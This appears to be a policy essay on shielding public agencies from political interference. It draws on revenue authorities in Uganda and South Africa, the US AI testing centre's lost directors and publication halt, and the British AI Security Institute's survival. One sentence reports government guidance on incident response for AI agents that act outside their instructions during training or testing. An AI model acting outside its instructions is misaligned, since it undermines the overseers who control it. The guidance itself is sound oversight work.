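The Uganda Revenue Authority opened in 1991 and paid its staff several times as much as the civil service did. Tax revenue rose from about 7 percent of GDP in 1991 to about 12 percent in 1996. It then slipped and stagnated for years, while complaints of corruption grew. The economy was recovering from civil war in the early 1990s, so some of the gain would probably have come anyway.

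Odd-Helge Fjeldstad's *Corruption in Tax Administration* (2005) explains the decline. Relatives expected officials with good salaries to share them, so higher pay brought larger demands. Some officials dismissed for corruption became tax advisers to businesses and still knew whom to approach inside the authority. President Yoweri Museveni strongly backed the authority at first, but politicians later interfered in its appointments and in individual tax cases.

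Uganda's revenue authority lost several years to its decline before it began to recover. In 2004 a new head, Allen Kagina, took over and made the staff reapply for their jobs, and the authority's performance and reputation improved.

Cross-country studies disagree about how much these authorities helped. *Tax Innovations and Public Revenues in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Ahlerup, Baskaran and Bigsten, 2015) used data on 47 countries from 1980 to 2010 and found that the authorities seemed to raise revenue in the short and medium term but not in the long run. *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Roel Dom, 2019) found no robust evidence of any gain, while economists at the International Monetary Fund had earlier found a large one. Governments often create such an authority when they are already serious about collecting tax, so its effect is hard to isolate.

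South Africa's tax service was among the most respected public bodies in the country when President Jacob Zuma appointed Tom Moyane to run it in 2014. Moyane brought in the consultants Bain & Company and reorganised the service. A judicial inquiry under the retired judge Robert Nugent found in 2018 that the reorganisation had displaced about 200 managers, many of them into posts with no real work, and had broken up the unit that dealt with the largest companies. All this happened without any change to the law that established the service, which let the president choose its head.

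### CAISSI since 2025

The American testing centre has changed its name twice and its leader several times in less than two years. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, and the institute was absent from that month's AI summit in Paris. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that a draft announcement gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities as before. The administration's final name dropped the word "safety", but supporters were relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with support from both parties.

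In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only just realised he used to work there. The department said it had decided on someone else while Burns was completing his paperwork, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Either account gives other experts from frontier developers a reason to hesitate before applying.

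His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026)). Nearly four months later the post was still empty, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was running both NIST and the centre.

#### The halt to publication

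In June, Trump administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). The officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and wanted the pause while they implemented Trump's order on testing. The centre could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

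The halt was narrower than it sounded. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (NIST, 2026). Six days later, the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Both reports assess Chinese models, and the second uses American ones only for comparison.

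The centre has also kept issuing guidance. In October it published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing, including notifying the government (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). NIST is collecting comments until February 2027 on its draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The staff can evidently still do good work, but the public no longer sees their assessments of the models most Americans use.

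The centre had the mixed support that Carpenter's theory calls for, but it wasn't enough. OpenAI asked for a stronger centre the week before the halt. Later in June a Republican senator, Ted Budd, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that public findings help American developers and researchers (Budd (2026)). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the departures and the blocked reports (Khanna (2026)). He pointed out that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing evaluations of censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI Action Plan required.

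The support probably failed because it came from people with no vote on the matter and little to lose. A senator risks almost nothing by writing a letter, and officials can ignore it. Wiley's allies could turn voters against a politician, but few voters had heard of CAISSI. A centre that can't publish will also struggle to become better known.

#### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices (ABC News). Critics fear that this will politicise decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that the centre may soften its findings to please the industry. Nobody has identified a finding that officials altered, but outsiders would struggle to do so because an informal arrangement leaves few records.

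Others argue that staff who work closer to Trump's circle could gain prominence and perhaps money. The argument is serious because the centre's formal independence did little to help it in June, when a few presidential advisers decided what happened to Mythos and Fable. A private finding that reaches the right official may change more than a public report that officials ignore. The centre wrote the October guidance with the National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agency, which is some evidence that it is still involved in these discussions. But the White House left it off the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models (Morris, in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*).

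The centre may be gaining influence over decisions while losing the ability to disagree with them in public. So far the evidence for the loss is stronger, because the publication halt and the dismissal have happened but the extra money hasn't arrived.

Influence through the White House also lasts only as long as the people there keep their jobs. In November the administration fired Cairncross after a string of technology outages, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). No law would stop his successor from restoring the centre's reports or suppressing them further.

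### Why the British institute lasted

UK AISI opened under a Conservative government in 2023. Labour won the general election in July 2024, kept the institute and its funding, and renamed it in February 2025. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, stayed throughout. The institute has no stronger legal basis than CAISI, so a statute can't explain the difference between them.

UK AISI has lasted in good part because of luck with the election, and it has never faced a government that opposed it. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, so it had good reason to keep a body that understood those models. Trump, by contrast, had campaigned on cancelling President Biden's AI policy.

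The way Britain staffs its government also helps it keep capacity. A new prime minister replaces ministers and their personal advisers, while civil servants stay. A new American president fills about 4,000 posts across the government, and the White House could dismiss the head of a small testing centre without a formal process.

The institute had also made itself useful to other parts of government. According to Transformer, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, in 2025. If ministers closed the institute, security officials would lose something they use. This gives it supporters besides the AI companies and campaigners who praise its research, much as Carpenter would recommend.

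Ministers made a concession when they changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it towards subjects that both main parties care about and away from those most likely to start a political fight. CAISSI's leaders accepted a similar change of emphasis a few months later and still lost their freedom to publish, so the concession probably isn't what saved the British institute.

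UK AISI also continues to publish, so anyone can read what it does with its money. In July 2026 it released its results on how well two open-weight models could carry out cyberattacks, and announced that it would test Kimi K3 once its developer released it. One case isn't enough to determine which of these advantages mattered most, and a hostile government might overcome all of them.

### Which protections have held

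Legislators have several ways to protect an agency in advance, and each one guards against a different kind of attack:

| Protection | What it makes harder | What a hostile government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Closing or renaming the agency by order | Leave posts empty, appoint an unsympathetic head |
| Multi-year budget | Threatening the agency every year | Reopen the budget, or cut it at the next review |
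| Fee income | Starving the agency of money | Stop it from spending, or lower the cap on fees |
| Duty to publish | Hiding unwelcome findings | Classify them, delay, or test less |
| Fixed terms | Dismissing leaders for their conclusions | Dismiss them anyway and fight in court |

#### Statutes

Regulators established by statute take longer to abolish. Britain's Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, had been a statutory body since 1983. Ministers announced its abolition in 2010, but this required a new act of Parliament, and the commission didn't close until 2015. Councils then relied on private audit firms, with no equivalent body in charge. By the September 2023 deadline, only about 1 percent of English local bodies had published audited accounts for the previous financial year.

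American law has recently done less to delay the loss of an agency. Congress had recognised the US Agency for International Development in a 1998 statute, yet the Trump administration dismantled most of it within months in 2025 without a new statute. A law setting out CAISI's duties would still help, because staff and members of Congress could cite it in court.

Some conservatives want such a law for their own reasons. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) notes that the centre has no statute and wants Congress to protect its mission from "political turnover". He is concerned that a future Democratic administration might give the centre work on diversity and discrimination, which he wants the law to forbid. Agreement between the parties that the centre should be permanent is valuable, but they would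 still have to settle what it may study.

#### Money

Britain's spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years at a time, which has worked fairly well. American agencies depend on Congress to fund them each year, and when Congress missed the deadline in autumn 2025, much of the government stopped work for 43 days.

Fees and other funding outside the yearly budget protect an agency from legislators better than from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and asked the Federal Reserve for no more money. He then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 staff, but lawsuits delayed the dismissals. In July Congress cut the limit on the Bureau's funding by almost half.

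The accounting board's fees didn't protect it either. In 2025 the House voted to fold it into the SEC, and only the Senate's budget rules stopped the plan.

The FDA is a better example. Its drug-review fees must supplement normal government funding, so cutting that funding could cost the agency the fees too. When the administration announced the 2025 cuts, it promised to spare the reviewers. The fees may not be the only reason, since drug companies and patients would have noticed slower approvals. But the promise didn't cover many of the support staff the reviewers relied on.

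#### Duties to publish

A general right to information is a weak protection. Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that sued over the White House's testing framework, reached an agreement with the government in September 2026, but the administration still withheld the key documents, according to The Information. Trump's AI Action Plan offered even weaker protection, because it told the centre to publish its evaluations of Chinese models only "as appropriate".

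A stricter duty would specify which document is due and when. Congress could, for example, require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days and to give a committee the classified details. Officials could still delay, but everyone would know a report was missing.

#### Fixed terms

The president appoints the 24 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, for six-year terms. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all of them and gave no reason until three days later (Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026)). The foundation already had no director or deputy director and had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, as AIP reports.

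The head of GAO, by contrast, has a 15-year term that the president can't end alone, because removal takes an act of Congress or impeachment. Gene Dodaro served his full term, from 2010 to 2025, while his auditors criticised administrations of both parties. GAO works for Congress, which makes it easier to shield from the president than an agency in the Department of Commerce. A fixed term for CAISI's director would give little protection unless the law also limited who could end it and on what grounds.
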